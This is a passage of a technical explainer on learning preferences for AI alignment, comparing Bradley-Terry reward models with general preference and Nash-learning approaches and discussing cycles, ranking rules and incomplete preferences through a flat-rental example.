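Swapping x and y reverses the sign of s exactly. Suppose the model gives A log-odds of 1.2 against B when A comes first, and gives B log-odds of −0.4 against A when B comes first. A's probability is then 0.77 in the first run and 0.60 in the second. Averaging the two log-odds for A gives (1.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8, a probability of 0.69, and cancels a constant bonus of 0.4 for the first position. However, every comparison now takes two runs.

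As with the intransitive kernel, order independence doesn't rule out cycles.

### The general preference model

Zhang and colleagues' general preference model is independent of order by design, and it processes each response only once. A language model with an extra output layer converts each response into a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest case the vector has two components, (a, b), and the log-odds that x beats y are

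s(x, y) = a_x·b_y − b_x·a_y.

This product is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that swapping x and y reverses its sign, so the score of a response against itself is zero, which gives a probability of ½. Larger models use k pairs of components and add the k products.

Peter Fishburn used skew-symmetric products in the early 1980s to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory to preferences that may be cyclic, as Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) note in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*.

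The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has the vector (r, 1), where r is its reward, so that s(x, y) = r_x − r_y. The vectors then all end on one straight line, and the response further along it in the direction of higher reward is more likely to win.

For a cycle, we place the vectors around a circle instead. If all vectors have length L, the product equals L² times the sine of the angle from x to y, measured anticlockwise, so x is more likely to beat y if y lies less than half a turn ahead. We put A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°. Each flat is then 120° behind the one it should beat, and sin 120° ≈ 0.866. For the 2/3 cycle, each score must be ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so L² = 0.693/0.866 ≈ 0.80 and L ≈ 0.895. The vectors are

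A = (0.895, 0), B = (−0.447, 0.775), C = (−0.447, −0.775).

We can check all three pairs:

- s(A, B) = 0.895 × 0.775 − 0 × (−0.447) ≈ 0.693
- s(B, C) = (−0.447) × (−0.775) − 0.775 × (−0.447) ≈ 0.693
- s(C, A) = (−0.447) × 0 − (−0.775) × 0.895 ≈ 0.693

Log-odds of ln 2 correspond to a probability of 2/3, so the model reproduces the cycle exactly. Its log loss is 0.637 nats, the lowest possible, compared with 0.693 for the best utility model.

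No utility function can represent a preference for flat A over B, B over C and C over A, since it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). This is because utilities are ordered along a line. One number per flat can still represent the cycle if the numbers are angles on a circle, such as 0°, 120° and 240°, because no position on a circle is the highest.

### How many dimensions a relation needs

Two components can fit any table of log-odds among three options, with or without a cycle, but not every table among four. Suppose a new flat D beats A, B and C, which still form a cycle. With two components, all three would have to lie within half a turn ahead of D. The one closest to D would then beat the other two, so the three could not form a cycle.

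Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2n components can represent any table of log-odds among n options. Their proof simply stores half of each option's row in that option's vector. The vectors in their experiments have only two to eight components, so the theorem doesn't show that those models can represent every relation among many responses.

Huang and colleagues handle the case of flat D by adding a utility to the circular part:

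s(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) + (skew-symmetric product).

If D has a utility of 2, the other flats have a utility of 0, and D's vector is at most as long as theirs, the circular part changes D's log-odds by at most 0.80. D then beats each of the others with a probability of at least 0.77, and the cycle among them is unchanged.

They also argue that without the added utility, no fixed number of components can represent a dominant option alongside every cycle. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. In their example, a single pair of components could produce the same scores, leaving another pair free to make the dominant option beat the others.

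In an experiment with artificial data of this kind, each prompt had three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat all three. The models first learned which response was dominant, raising accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. An accuracy of 75% is expected after the first stage, because half of the six pairs involve the dominant response and guessing gets half of the rest right. The hybrid model learned the dominant response faster than a four-component general preference model and ended with higher accuracy. The two-component version failed to learn the cycle.

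### Results on benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues first tested their general preference model on cycles they had constructed. They used responses with separate ratings for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities, and changed which quality decided the winner from one pair to the next. Their model got 100% of the comparisons right on all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model got 50% to 63%. (Any strict ranking of three options in a cycle gets two of the three pairs right, so a utility model could have reached 67%.) Because the cycles were constructed, this result shows that the model can learn cycles but doesn't show whether people's judgments contain them.

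They then trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses. Huang and colleagues later retrained both models, and trained their own hybrid, on a version of the same data. They also used RewardBench 2, in which a model has to pick out correct answers from several candidates. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the best number of components each team tried.

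| Test and base model | Trained by | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
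| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The largest gain, 7.44 points for Gemma 2B, shrank to 1.23 points in the second study, mostly because the retrained Bradley-Terry baseline scored almost five points higher. On RewardBench 2, the general preference model and the Bradley-Terry model scored about the same.

Results were also mixed when Zhang and colleagues used the models to train a chatbot with two self-play methods, which sample several responses from the chatbot, compare them with one another and make the winners more likely. On AlpacaEval 2.0, chatbots trained with the general preference model had higher win rates than those trained with the Bradley-Terry model in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. They also gave longer answers, which automated judges tend to favour, and after a correction for length their win rates were lower in 10 of the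 12. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the length-corrected win rates after three rounds of the same self-play method were 40.3% against 40.1% with one base model and 41.1% against 40.6% with the other.

Umer and colleagues report a much larger gain. They used reinforcement learning that samples eight responses to each prompt and reinforces those that do better than the rest of the group. The trained chatbot's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 41.92% with a Bradley-Terry reward and 56.51% with a general preference model of six components, or three pairs. The chatbot trained with the general preference model also gave shorter answers and did better on three other benchmarks.

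### Whether the gains come from cycles

The RewardBench gains can't come from cycles in the test. Each prompt has one better and one worse response, so the labels contain no cycles, and a good enough utility model could get every pair right. RewardBench 2 ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, so its labels contain no cycles either.

The number of extra parameters is an unlikely explanation too. Gemma 2B summarises a text in 2,048 numbers, so going from one output to six adds about 10,000 weights to a model with two billion. The vector may make training easier, or let the model combine several aspects of quality more flexibly. A comparison with a similarly flexible utility model would separate these effects from the ability to represent cycles, but neither study makes one.

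Huang and colleagues found direct evidence that the cyclic part also learns ordinary rankings. The vectors in a purely cyclic part should average to zero, but in one of their trained models they averaged (0.13, −0.51). This means some responses have a higher average score than others in the cyclic part, and that average is a utility. Huang and colleagues also varied the weights on the utility and cyclic parts during self-play training. Emphasising the utility part in the early rounds gave a length-corrected win rate of 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for constant weights and 38.7% for emphasising the cyclic part early.

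The 14.6-point gain that Umer and colleagues found may not come from the preference model alone, because they also made other changes. They computed an advantage over the group separately for each pair of components and put these advantages on a common scale, so that no single aspect of quality could dominate. They also added a controller that shifts weight between the pairs when one begins to dominate. Performance fell by about 4 points when they scaled all the pairs together instead of separately, and by 3.7 points when they switched off the controller.

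Their most informative run used a single pair of components and gave 44.21%. One pair leaves nothing to rebalance, so this run differs from the Bradley-Terry run mainly in its preference model, and it gained only 2.3 points. Umer and colleagues describe this case as equivalent to a scalar reward, but one pair of components can already represent a cycle, as the circle shows. The other 12.3 points came with the second and third pairs, so they are not evidence that cycles matter. Several ordinary reward models, scaled separately and combined with the same controller, might do equally well, but none of their five baselines tests this.

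### The cost of comparing pairs

A model that processes two responses together needs K(K − 1)/2 runs to compare K candidates, and twice as many if we run each pair in both orders. For 5 candidates that is 10 or 20 runs, and for 100 it is 4,950 or 9,900. A utility model needs 100 runs for 100 candidates.

For 100 responses, the general preference model also needs only 100 forward passes, because it computes each response's vector once. Each of the 4,950 pairs then takes only a few multiplications to compare. However, the model must summarise each response without access to the one it will be compared with. A model that processes both responses together can compare them line by line, which may help when two long answers differ in a single step.

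A learned preference relation can contain cycles even when the true preferences don't. Suppose a tenant ranks the flats A ≻ B ≻ C, and three separate classifiers each predict her preference between two of them correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. The predictions form a cycle if only the one for A and C is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, or if only that one is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. So the model predicts a cycle for 9% of tenants like her. With ten flats there are 120 sets of three, and we should expect about 11 of them to be cyclic. A utility model makes errors too, but its predictions always form a ranking, whereas a relation model needs a further step to produce one.

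## Turning a learned relation into a ranking or a choice

A utility model ranks flats by sorting their scores. A relation model gives only the probable winner of each pair, and if these predictions form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them. We then need a rule to decide which predictions to overrule. Three rules are in common use, and they can give different results even for three flats.

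Suppose a relation model predicts that a tenant prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.65, and C to A with probability 0.6. The probability that she prefers A to C, written P(A, C), is then 0.4.

### The ranking of greatest agreement

Cohen and colleagues measure a ranking's agreement with a relation by adding up P(x, y) over all pairs in which the ranking puts x above y. The ranking A, B, C has the highest agreement, 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.65 = 1.95. The next best is C, A, B with 1.85, and the worst is C, B, A with 1.05. The best ranking contradicts only the prediction that C beats A, which is the least confident of the three. Whenever three options form a cycle, the ranking with the highest agreement contradicts only the least confident prediction.

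If the probabilities are correct and the tenant has an unknown ranking, the agreement is the expected number of pairs in the right order. Hüllermeier and colleagues note that this rule is therefore best if we judge rankings by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that depends only on how many pairs are in the wrong order. Voting theorists call the result a Kemeny-optimal ranking.

The rule also makes sense if we think the cycle is a mistake. Suppose the tenant has a ranking, and each yes-or-no prediction is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Each prediction that a ranking contradicts makes the whole set of predictions nine times less likely under that ranking, so the most likely ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest predictions.

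Three flats can be ranked in only six ways, but 20 flats can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. A program can find the best ranking without listing them all. Whichever flat comes last in the best ranking, the others must be in their own best order, so the program only needs to store one result for each subset of flats. That is about a million results for 20 flats, but about 10³⁰ for 100.

Cohen and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any ranking reaches a given level of agreement with the learned relation. We can quickly check the agreement of a proposed ranking, but no known method always finds the best ranking in polynomial time. Such a method could be adapted to solve, also in polynomial time, every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

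Their proof starts from cyclic ordering, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Given a list of triples (a, b, c), we have to arrange all the items so that each triple appears in the order a, b, c or b, c, a or c, a, b. For each triple, the proof adds three of the ranking "experts" whose weighted votes make up the preference function. The first ranks a above b, the second ranks b above c, and the third ranks c above a. Each gives ½ to all other pairs.

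With a single triple, a then beats b with a value of (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3, which gives the 2/3 cycle from earlier. A ranking agrees with two of the three experts if it keeps the triple in cyclic order, and with only one otherwise. The total agreement therefore reaches its highest conceivable value exactly when every triple is in cyclic order, so a fast algorithm for finding the best ranking would also solve cyclic ordering quickly.

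The problem remains NP-complete when each expert sorts the options into just three levels, but it is easy with two. If each expert only approves or rejects each flat, then P(x, y) − P(y, x) is the total weight of the experts who approve x minus the total weight of those who approve y. These totals are a utility function, so there are no cycles and we can sort the flats by their totals.

### The greedy approximation

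For larger problems, Cohen and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm. It gives each option a potential, which is the sum of its probabilities of winning minus the sum of its probabilities of losing. The algorithm ranks the option with the highest potential first, then recomputes the potentials among the remaining options to choose the next one, and repeats until all are ranked.

In the example, the potentials are 0.6 for A, −0.1 for C and −0.5 for B, so the algorithm ranks A first. With A removed, the potentials are 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 for B and −0.3 for C, so B comes second. The resulting ranking, A, B, C, is the best one. B started behind C only because A is strongly preferred to B, and that comparison no longer counts after A is removed.

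The greedy ranking always has at least half of the greatest possible agreement. At each step, the potentials of the remaining options add up to zero, so the highest is never negative. This means that when the algorithm picks an option, the weight favoring it over the other remaining options is at least as large as the weight favoring them over it. Summed over all steps, the ranking agrees with at least half of the total weight, and the greatest possible agreement is at most the total weight.

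This is a weak guarantee. The weights of a ranking and its reverse add up to the total weight, so picking any ranking at random and keeping the better of it and its reverse also gets at least half. In the example, even the worst ranking meets the guarantee, since 1.05 is more than half of 1.95.

The algorithm does much better in practice, especially if we first find the cycles. We draw an arrow from the likelier winner of each pair to the loser, and put two options in the same group if we can follow arrows from each to the other. Every best ranking agrees with all arrows between groups, so only the order within each group is hard to find. For a group of five, a program can try all 120 orders. In Cohen and colleagues' web-search experiments, the average group had fewer than five members. On random preference functions with up to nine options, the greedy algorithm with this grouping came within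 about 5% of the best ranking.

### Weighted voting

A simpler rule scores each option by adding up its probabilities of beating the others, then sorts by score. A gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.30, C gets 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95 and B gets 0.1 + 0.65 = 0.75, so the ranking is A, C, B. This differs from the ranking of greatest agreement because B's low probability of beating A puts its score below C's, even though B would probably beat C.

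Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it, so in an election with m candidates, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points and their last gets zero. A candidate's average score over all voters is therefore the sum, over its rivals, of the share of voters who prefer it to that rival.

Hüllermeier and colleagues proved that voting maximizes the expected Spearman correlation with the true ranking, provided that the pairwise probabilities are exactly those of some probability distribution over rankings. Spearman's correlation is based on the squared difference between an option's predicted and true positions, summed over all options. The proof has two steps:

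- An option's position is 1 plus the number of options above it, so its expected position is m minus its votes. Sorting by votes is the same as sorting by expected position.
- The expected squared difference for an option is the variance of its true position plus the squared distance between its predicted and expected positions. We can't change the variance, and the remaining distances are smallest in total when the predicted order follows the expected positions.

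The condition fails in our example. Probabilities that come from a distribution over rankings must satisfy the triangle inequalities from the experiments on human choice, so the three probabilities around a cycle can't add up to more than 2. Here they add up to 2.15. Separately trained classifiers can easily produce such numbers. Hüllermeier and colleagues acknowledge that independent training is "not fully legitimate" for this reason, though they say violations have been uncommon in their experience.

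A slightly milder cycle meets the condition and shows the same disagreement between the two rules. Suppose 40% of tenants like this one rank the flats A, B, C, 35% rank them C, A, B, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them A, C, B. Then A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.55.

| Predicted ranking | Rule that chooses it | Expected number of pairs in the wrong order | Expected Spearman correlation |
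|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Greatest agreement | 1.15 | 0.150 |
| A, C, B | Voting | 1.35 | 0.225 |

Each rule is best by its own measure. Spearman's correlation penalizes an error of two places four times as much as an error of one. For the 35% whose ranking is C, A, B, the prediction A, B, C puts C two places too low, while A, C, B puts every flat within one place of its true position.

Real classifiers never give exactly correct probabilities, so it matters how well voting works when the probabilities are wrong. Hüllermeier and Vanderlooy (2009) compared voting with a more elaborate rule that is optimal under specific assumptions about the classifiers. Voting approximated that rule well and was more robust when the assumptions failed.

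Voting also discards part of what a relation model adds. As noted earlier, a fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually had, so if we have compared every pair equally often, sorting by utility gives the same order as counting votes. In that case, a relation model followed by voting has no advantage over Bradley-Terry if we only want to rank those options.

Voting can also fail to rank first an option that beats every other. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.9. B gets 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35 votes and A gets 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, so B comes first. The ranking with the greatest agreement always puts an option that beats all others first, because moving it to the top can only increase the agreement.

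### A mixture that no option beats

In the original example, both rules put A first, although the tenant would probably choose C over A. In a cycle, every flat loses to some other flat. We can avoid this problem by choosing at random, with probabilities such that no flat beats our choice more than half the time on average.

This mixture is a solution to a game in which two players each name a flat without knowing the other's choice, and the one whose flat the tenant prefers wins. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists for any table of probabilities. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the mixture to evaluate AI agents and also calls it the von Neumann winner and the maximal lottery.

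Let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing A, B and C. In our cycle, each flat must beat the mixture with probability 0.5. A's probability of winning is 0.4 above this against B and 0.1 below it against C, so 0.4b = 0.1c. The same reasoning gives 0.15c = 0.4a for B and 0.1a = 0.15b for C. The solution is a ≈ 0.23, b ≈ 0.15 and c ≈ 0.62.

In any cycle of three, an option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the largest share because A beats B by the largest margin. If we chose C less often, A would beat the mixture because its wins over B would outweigh its losses to C.

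So the mixture favours C, even though C would win only 47.5% of the time against a random choice between the other two flats, while A would win 65%. This is because the mixture is chosen to do well against the strongest opponent rather than the average one. Someone who always offers A loses 60% of the time to an opponent who offers C, whereas the mixture wins half the time against any flat. If the opponent picks a flat at random, A is clearly the better choice.

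A tenant needs only one flat, and whichever flat we draw from the mixture, some other flat still beats it. The mixture is more useful for a system that chooses many times or for many people.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model already chooses its responses at random, so researchers can train it towards such a mixture. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) fit a relation model to human comparisons and use it as the payoff of a game between two language models. They aim for a model whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as choosing the policy with the highest worst-case probability of winning.

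Munos and colleagues use an example with three kinds of people and three answers to illustrate the difference from a reward model. One kind prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Each kind is indifferent about the other two pairs. If the three kinds are equally common, the pooled preferences form the 2/3 cycle, and the equilibrium gives each answer probability 1/3.

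Now suppose the group that prefers answer 2 to answer 1 is slightly smaller than the others, with 30.3% of people against 34.8% in each other group. The equilibrium barely changes, to 34.8% for answers 1 and 2 and 30.3% for answer 3. But answer 1 now has the highest Bradley-Terry reward, so a model that maximises reward always gives answer 1. If the same group were slightly larger than the others, the model would always give answer 2.

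The contrast is smaller in practice, because when the rewards are nearly equal, RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the model giving all three answers.

Nash learning usually includes the same penalty. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, state the condition that the resulting equilibrium satisfies. In the notation used earlier for RLHF, it is

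π(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(w(y)/β)/Z,

where w(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π itself. This is the RLHF formula with the reward replaced by a win rate. The win rate depends on π, so training has to approach the solution in steps. The table shows the solution for our three flats if the reference model chooses each one equally often.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
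| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| No penalty | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

A strong penalty gives the same order as voting, because it keeps the opponent close to the reference model, which makes w(y) close to the average win rate. C ranks above A only when the penalty is weak.

Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, the first step of a simple Nash algorithm gives nearly the same model as RLHF with each response's average preference as its reward. The cyclic part first affects the model at the second step, and later steps change little. Nash learning therefore differs much from RLHF only if the cycles are strong relative to the penalty.

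In Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, the current model and an opponent each produce a response. The reward is the relation model's probability that the current model's response is preferred. The opponent is a blend of the current model and the initial one, so the program doesn't have to store earlier versions. Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing text. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models.

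The penalty also makes training converge to a different mixture from the true equilibrium, as the table shows. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm without a penalty converges to the true equilibrium if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. Our cycle meets this condition, but a set in which one response beats all the others doesn't.

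Developers can also compute the mixture without training the language model. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) draw N responses to a prompt, compare every pair with a relation model and find the equilibrium by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. With 64 responses, this takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

They tested the method on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. A language model judged the chosen responses against reference answers, and draws counted as half a win.

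| Dataset | Win rate of the original model | Win rate with the equilibrium over 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

On TLDR, the result was about as good as that of a DPO-trained version of the model. However, any sensible way of choosing among 64 responses should beat taking a single one, so these gains don't show that choosing by equilibrium works better than voting would.

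Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the mixture is close to the true equilibrium if the relation model is accurate enough. On their distance measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the mixture is at most 3εC from the equilibrium, where ε is the relation model's typical error and C is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely response. With 1,000 equally likely responses, C is 1,000, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0003. They show that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Language models have far more than 1,000 possible responses, so the theorem guarantees little for real prompts.

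Koriyama and Liang argue that preparing for the strongest opponent is pessimistic and may not be what we want from a language model. In the 2/3 cycle, if the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, the equilibrium is the reference model, so training changes nothing. A person who wants one particular answer needs three draws on average, but only two if the system always moves from the current answer to the one that most people prefer to it.

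Horwitz and colleagues instead object that the game uses only average win rates. A response that half of people love and half hate can have the same win rate as one that everyone finds acceptable. They propose replacing the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

### Duplicates

The rules also differ in how they handle duplicate options, which are common among responses sampled from a language model. Suppose a website lists flat A several times, and the tenant is equally likely to choose either of two identical listings.

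| Rule | A listed once | A listed twice | A listed five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest agreement | A, B, C | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| Voting | A, C, B | A, C, B | C, A, B |
| Equilibrium mixture (A, B, C) | 0.23, 0.15, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.15, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.15, 0.62 |

When A is listed once, the ranking of greatest agreement places A above C, which contradicts one prediction, that C beats A. When A is listed twice, that order would contradict the prediction twice, and contradicting B's predicted win over C instead gives greater agreement. Under voting, each extra listing of A adds 0.6 votes to C but only 0.5 to each existing listing of A, so C eventually overtakes A. The equilibrium just divides A's share among its listings.

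Removing an option can also reverse the order of the others. If somebody else rents flat B, all three rules choose C over A, although both rankings had put A above C while B was available.

A reward model has a similar weakness. Munos and colleagues point out that its scores depend on which responses were in its training data, because each score summarises how a response compared with the others. A relation model's prediction for a pair doesn't directly depend on which other responses were in the data.

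### When no ranking is needed

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier observe that the target is often a single object or a set of relevant ones, not a full ranking. If one flat beats all the others, we can choose it and ignore any cycles among the rest. To find it, we go through the list once, keeping the winner of each comparison. A flat that beats all others can't lose, so if there is one, it is the flat left at the end. We then check that flat against those it hasn't been compared with. For 100 flats, this takes fewer than 200 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 4,950.

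If the final check fails, no flat beats all the others. If every pair has a likelier winner, there is still always a smallest set of flats that each beat every flat outside the set. This set is the top group in the version of the greedy algorithm that first finds the cycles. The tenant could visit just those flats and decide for herself. In the example, the set contains all three flats, so it doesn't narrow her choice.

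The same applies when a program learns how to act. According to Wirth and colleagues, the goal in preference-based reinforcement learning is a policy that produces undominated action sequences, meaning the expert prefers no other sequence to them. The order of the rejected sequences doesn't matter. If the relation leaves some pairs unranked, several options can be undominated, and choosing among them requires a different kind of rule.

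## Learning when some options are incomparable

A form that asks only whether flat A or flat B is better records a win for one even if the tenant cannot compare them. Danan (2005) notes in *Dissertation Abstract* that choices reveal a person's preferences straightforwardly if we assume those preferences are complete.

The utilities a model fits to such a pair depend on how she picks. If she tosses a coin, A and B win equally often and get the same utility, just as if she thought them equally good. If A wins 70% of the time, the model gives A a slightly higher utility and treats B's wins as noise. If she always picks the flat with the shorter commute when she is stuck, her answers look like a firm preference, and more forced choices wouldn't reveal that she couldn't compare the flats. The model would still predict her choices correctly, but we couldn't conclude that she would be worse off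 in the other flat.

### Improving one option slightly

We can use the earlier €10 cut in flat A's rent to distinguish coin tosses between incomparable flats from a tie. Suppose the tenant picks A over B half the time, and picks the cheaper version, A+, over A 95% of the time because only the rent differs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A and B then have equal utilities and A+ is ln 19 ≈ 2.94 above both, so she should also pick A+ over B 95% of the time. If she cannot compare A with B, €10 is unlikely to decide her choice, and she will still pick A+ over B about half the time.

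Ten answers about A+ and B are usually enough to tell whether A and B are tied or incomparable. The probability that she picks A+ at least eight times is 0.99 if A and B are tied, and 0.05 if she chooses by tossing a coin.

The coin-tosser's choices contain no cycle. If A+ beats B slightly more than half the time, the choices satisfy weak and moderate stochastic transitivity. They violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A+ to beat B at least 95% of the time. The cycle sum is about 2.94, but it would be zero under a Bradley-Terry model. So when a Bradley-Terry model fits badly, the cause may be incomparable options rather than cycles.

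A tenant with complete preferences can also produce this pattern. Two versions of one flat are easy to compare, but A+ and B differ in rent, size and commute, so she may make more mistakes when comparing them. To distinguish incomparability from mistakes, we have to let her do something other than choose one of the flats.

### Why a consistent person looks noisy

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that forcing a rational person to choose makes her look irrational to the program that learns from her. The paper models her with two utilities. Suppose the tenant's employer pays her rent, so she cares only about size and location, and she scores the four flats from earlier on both.

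| Flat | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 5 |

C is better than A on both scores, and D is better than B on both. The other four pairs involve a trade-off, and she cannot compare the flats in them.

If she has to choose anyway, she adds up the scores with a weight of w on size and 1 − w on location, but w varies from one question to the next. Let t be its average and τ its standard deviation, and let d₁ and d₂ be the leads of x over y on size and location. If w is roughly normally distributed, she picks x over y with probability

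Φ((t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂)/(τ·|d₁ − d₂|)).

The numerator is x's average lead. The denominator is the standard deviation of that lead, which is large when x is much better on one score and much worse on the other. The table shows the result for t = 0.6 and τ = 0.1.

| Pair | Her preference | How often she picks the first flat |
|---|---|---|
| C and A | C is better | 100% |
| D and B | D is better | 100% |
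| C and D | Incomparable | 50% |
| A and B | Incomparable | 50% |
| D and A | Incomparable | Almost 100% |
| C and B | Incomparable | 99% |

One utility function fits all six pairs, with C and D tied at the top and A and B tied below them. It represents two of the incomparable pairs as ties and the other two as clear preferences. If C's location score rises from 8 to 8.2, she always picks the improved flat over the original, but picks it over D only 56% of the time. If C and D were really tied, she would always pick it over D too.

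The program treats her as someone with a single utility function who makes mistakes. But her choice never changes on a pair that both her utility functions rank the same way, which is why Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon regard her as rational. There is some evidence that people's weights do shift in this way. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes experiments in which people gave the more prominent criterion more weight when choosing between options than when adjusting one option to match another.

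The mistake matters when a program has to decide whether to consult the person. In their model, the program can carry out its recommendation, leave things as they are, or ask her. If it treats her as error-prone and has no uncertainty about her utility, asking is never its best action, because she might overrule a good recommendation by mistake. If she can report that two options are incomparable, and the program keeps her utilities separate, they prove that asking is never worse than another action on all of her utilities at once. They conclude that current methods of aligning language models, which force people to pick one of two answers, are flawed from the start.

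That conclusion is too strong. The harmful result requires a program with no uncertainty, and the same work also shows that a program that models its uncertainty may do best to ask even an error-prone person. The result for separate utilities is also weaker than it may seem, because one action is rarely better than another on every utility when there are several.

### Experiments on incomplete preferences

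People who decline to choose between two options may simply be indifferent. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used a small bonus to rule this out. Participants could either commit to a lottery or a sum of cash at once, which raised the payoff slightly, or decide a week later. An indifferent person would commit, because either option with the bonus is better than either without it. Enough participants gave up the bonus for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". However, someone who expects her tastes or needs to change within the week might also give up the bonus, even if she can rank the options today.

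Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, used real goods. Participants saw all 26 possible sets of two or more headsets drawn from five. One group had to choose a headset from every set, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". One participant in four won a headset from a randomly selected set. Winners who had deferred on that set chose then and paid a fee of £1 in the first experiment or £0.50 in the second. Someone indifferent between two headsets would avoid the fee by picking either one. In the first experiment, winners could try the headsets before the final choice, so some people may have deferred to get information. The second experiment offered no new information, and people deferred about as often.

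Of the 154 people who were free to defer, 35% did so at least once, and those who did deferred on almost half of the sets on average. In the free group as a whole, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of the 128 people who were forced to choose. Part of this difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would never contradict themselves, which narrows the gap to 61% versus 57%.

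The effect was concentrated among people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire. Of these, 47% were consistent when forced to choose and 78% when free to defer, compared with 70% and 72% of decisive people. These figures do not include the correction. It is also unclear what some deferrals meant, because 58 people in the first experiment deferred at least once when only one headset was on offer. The analysis excludes these people, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that the main results hold when they are included.

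Some people might decline to choose because they like to hedge. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, examined participants who repeatedly let a random device choose between a lottery with known odds and one with unknown odds. About half of these participants behaved consistently with incomplete preferences, and about a third behaved as if they liked randomizing. Willingness to pay helps to distinguish these explanations, since a person who simply can't compare the options has no reason to pay for a coin toss.

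The most direct method is to offer separate answers for indifference and incomparability. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise, and another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank both "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know. A program then estimated their preferences and used the estimate to choose a gamble for them in a question they had not seen. The program ignored every pair marked "don't know", so participants had a reason to give that answer when a guess might make the estimate less accurate.

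Of the participants, 39% gave this answer at least once, but it accounted for only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave it did so for an average of 3.3 of 50 pairs. Participants ranked two gambles the same slightly more often, in 4.5% of comparisons.

Nielsen and Rigotti checked whether people understood the difference between ranking two gambles equally and not knowing how to rank them. When people compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two equally and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti also hid some of the payoffs, shown here as x and y, from another 200 people.

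| Payoffs of the two gambles | Ranked one higher | Ranked them the same | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 or x; $14 or x | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| $14 or x; $8 or x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| $14 or x; $14 or y | 13% | 51% | 36% |

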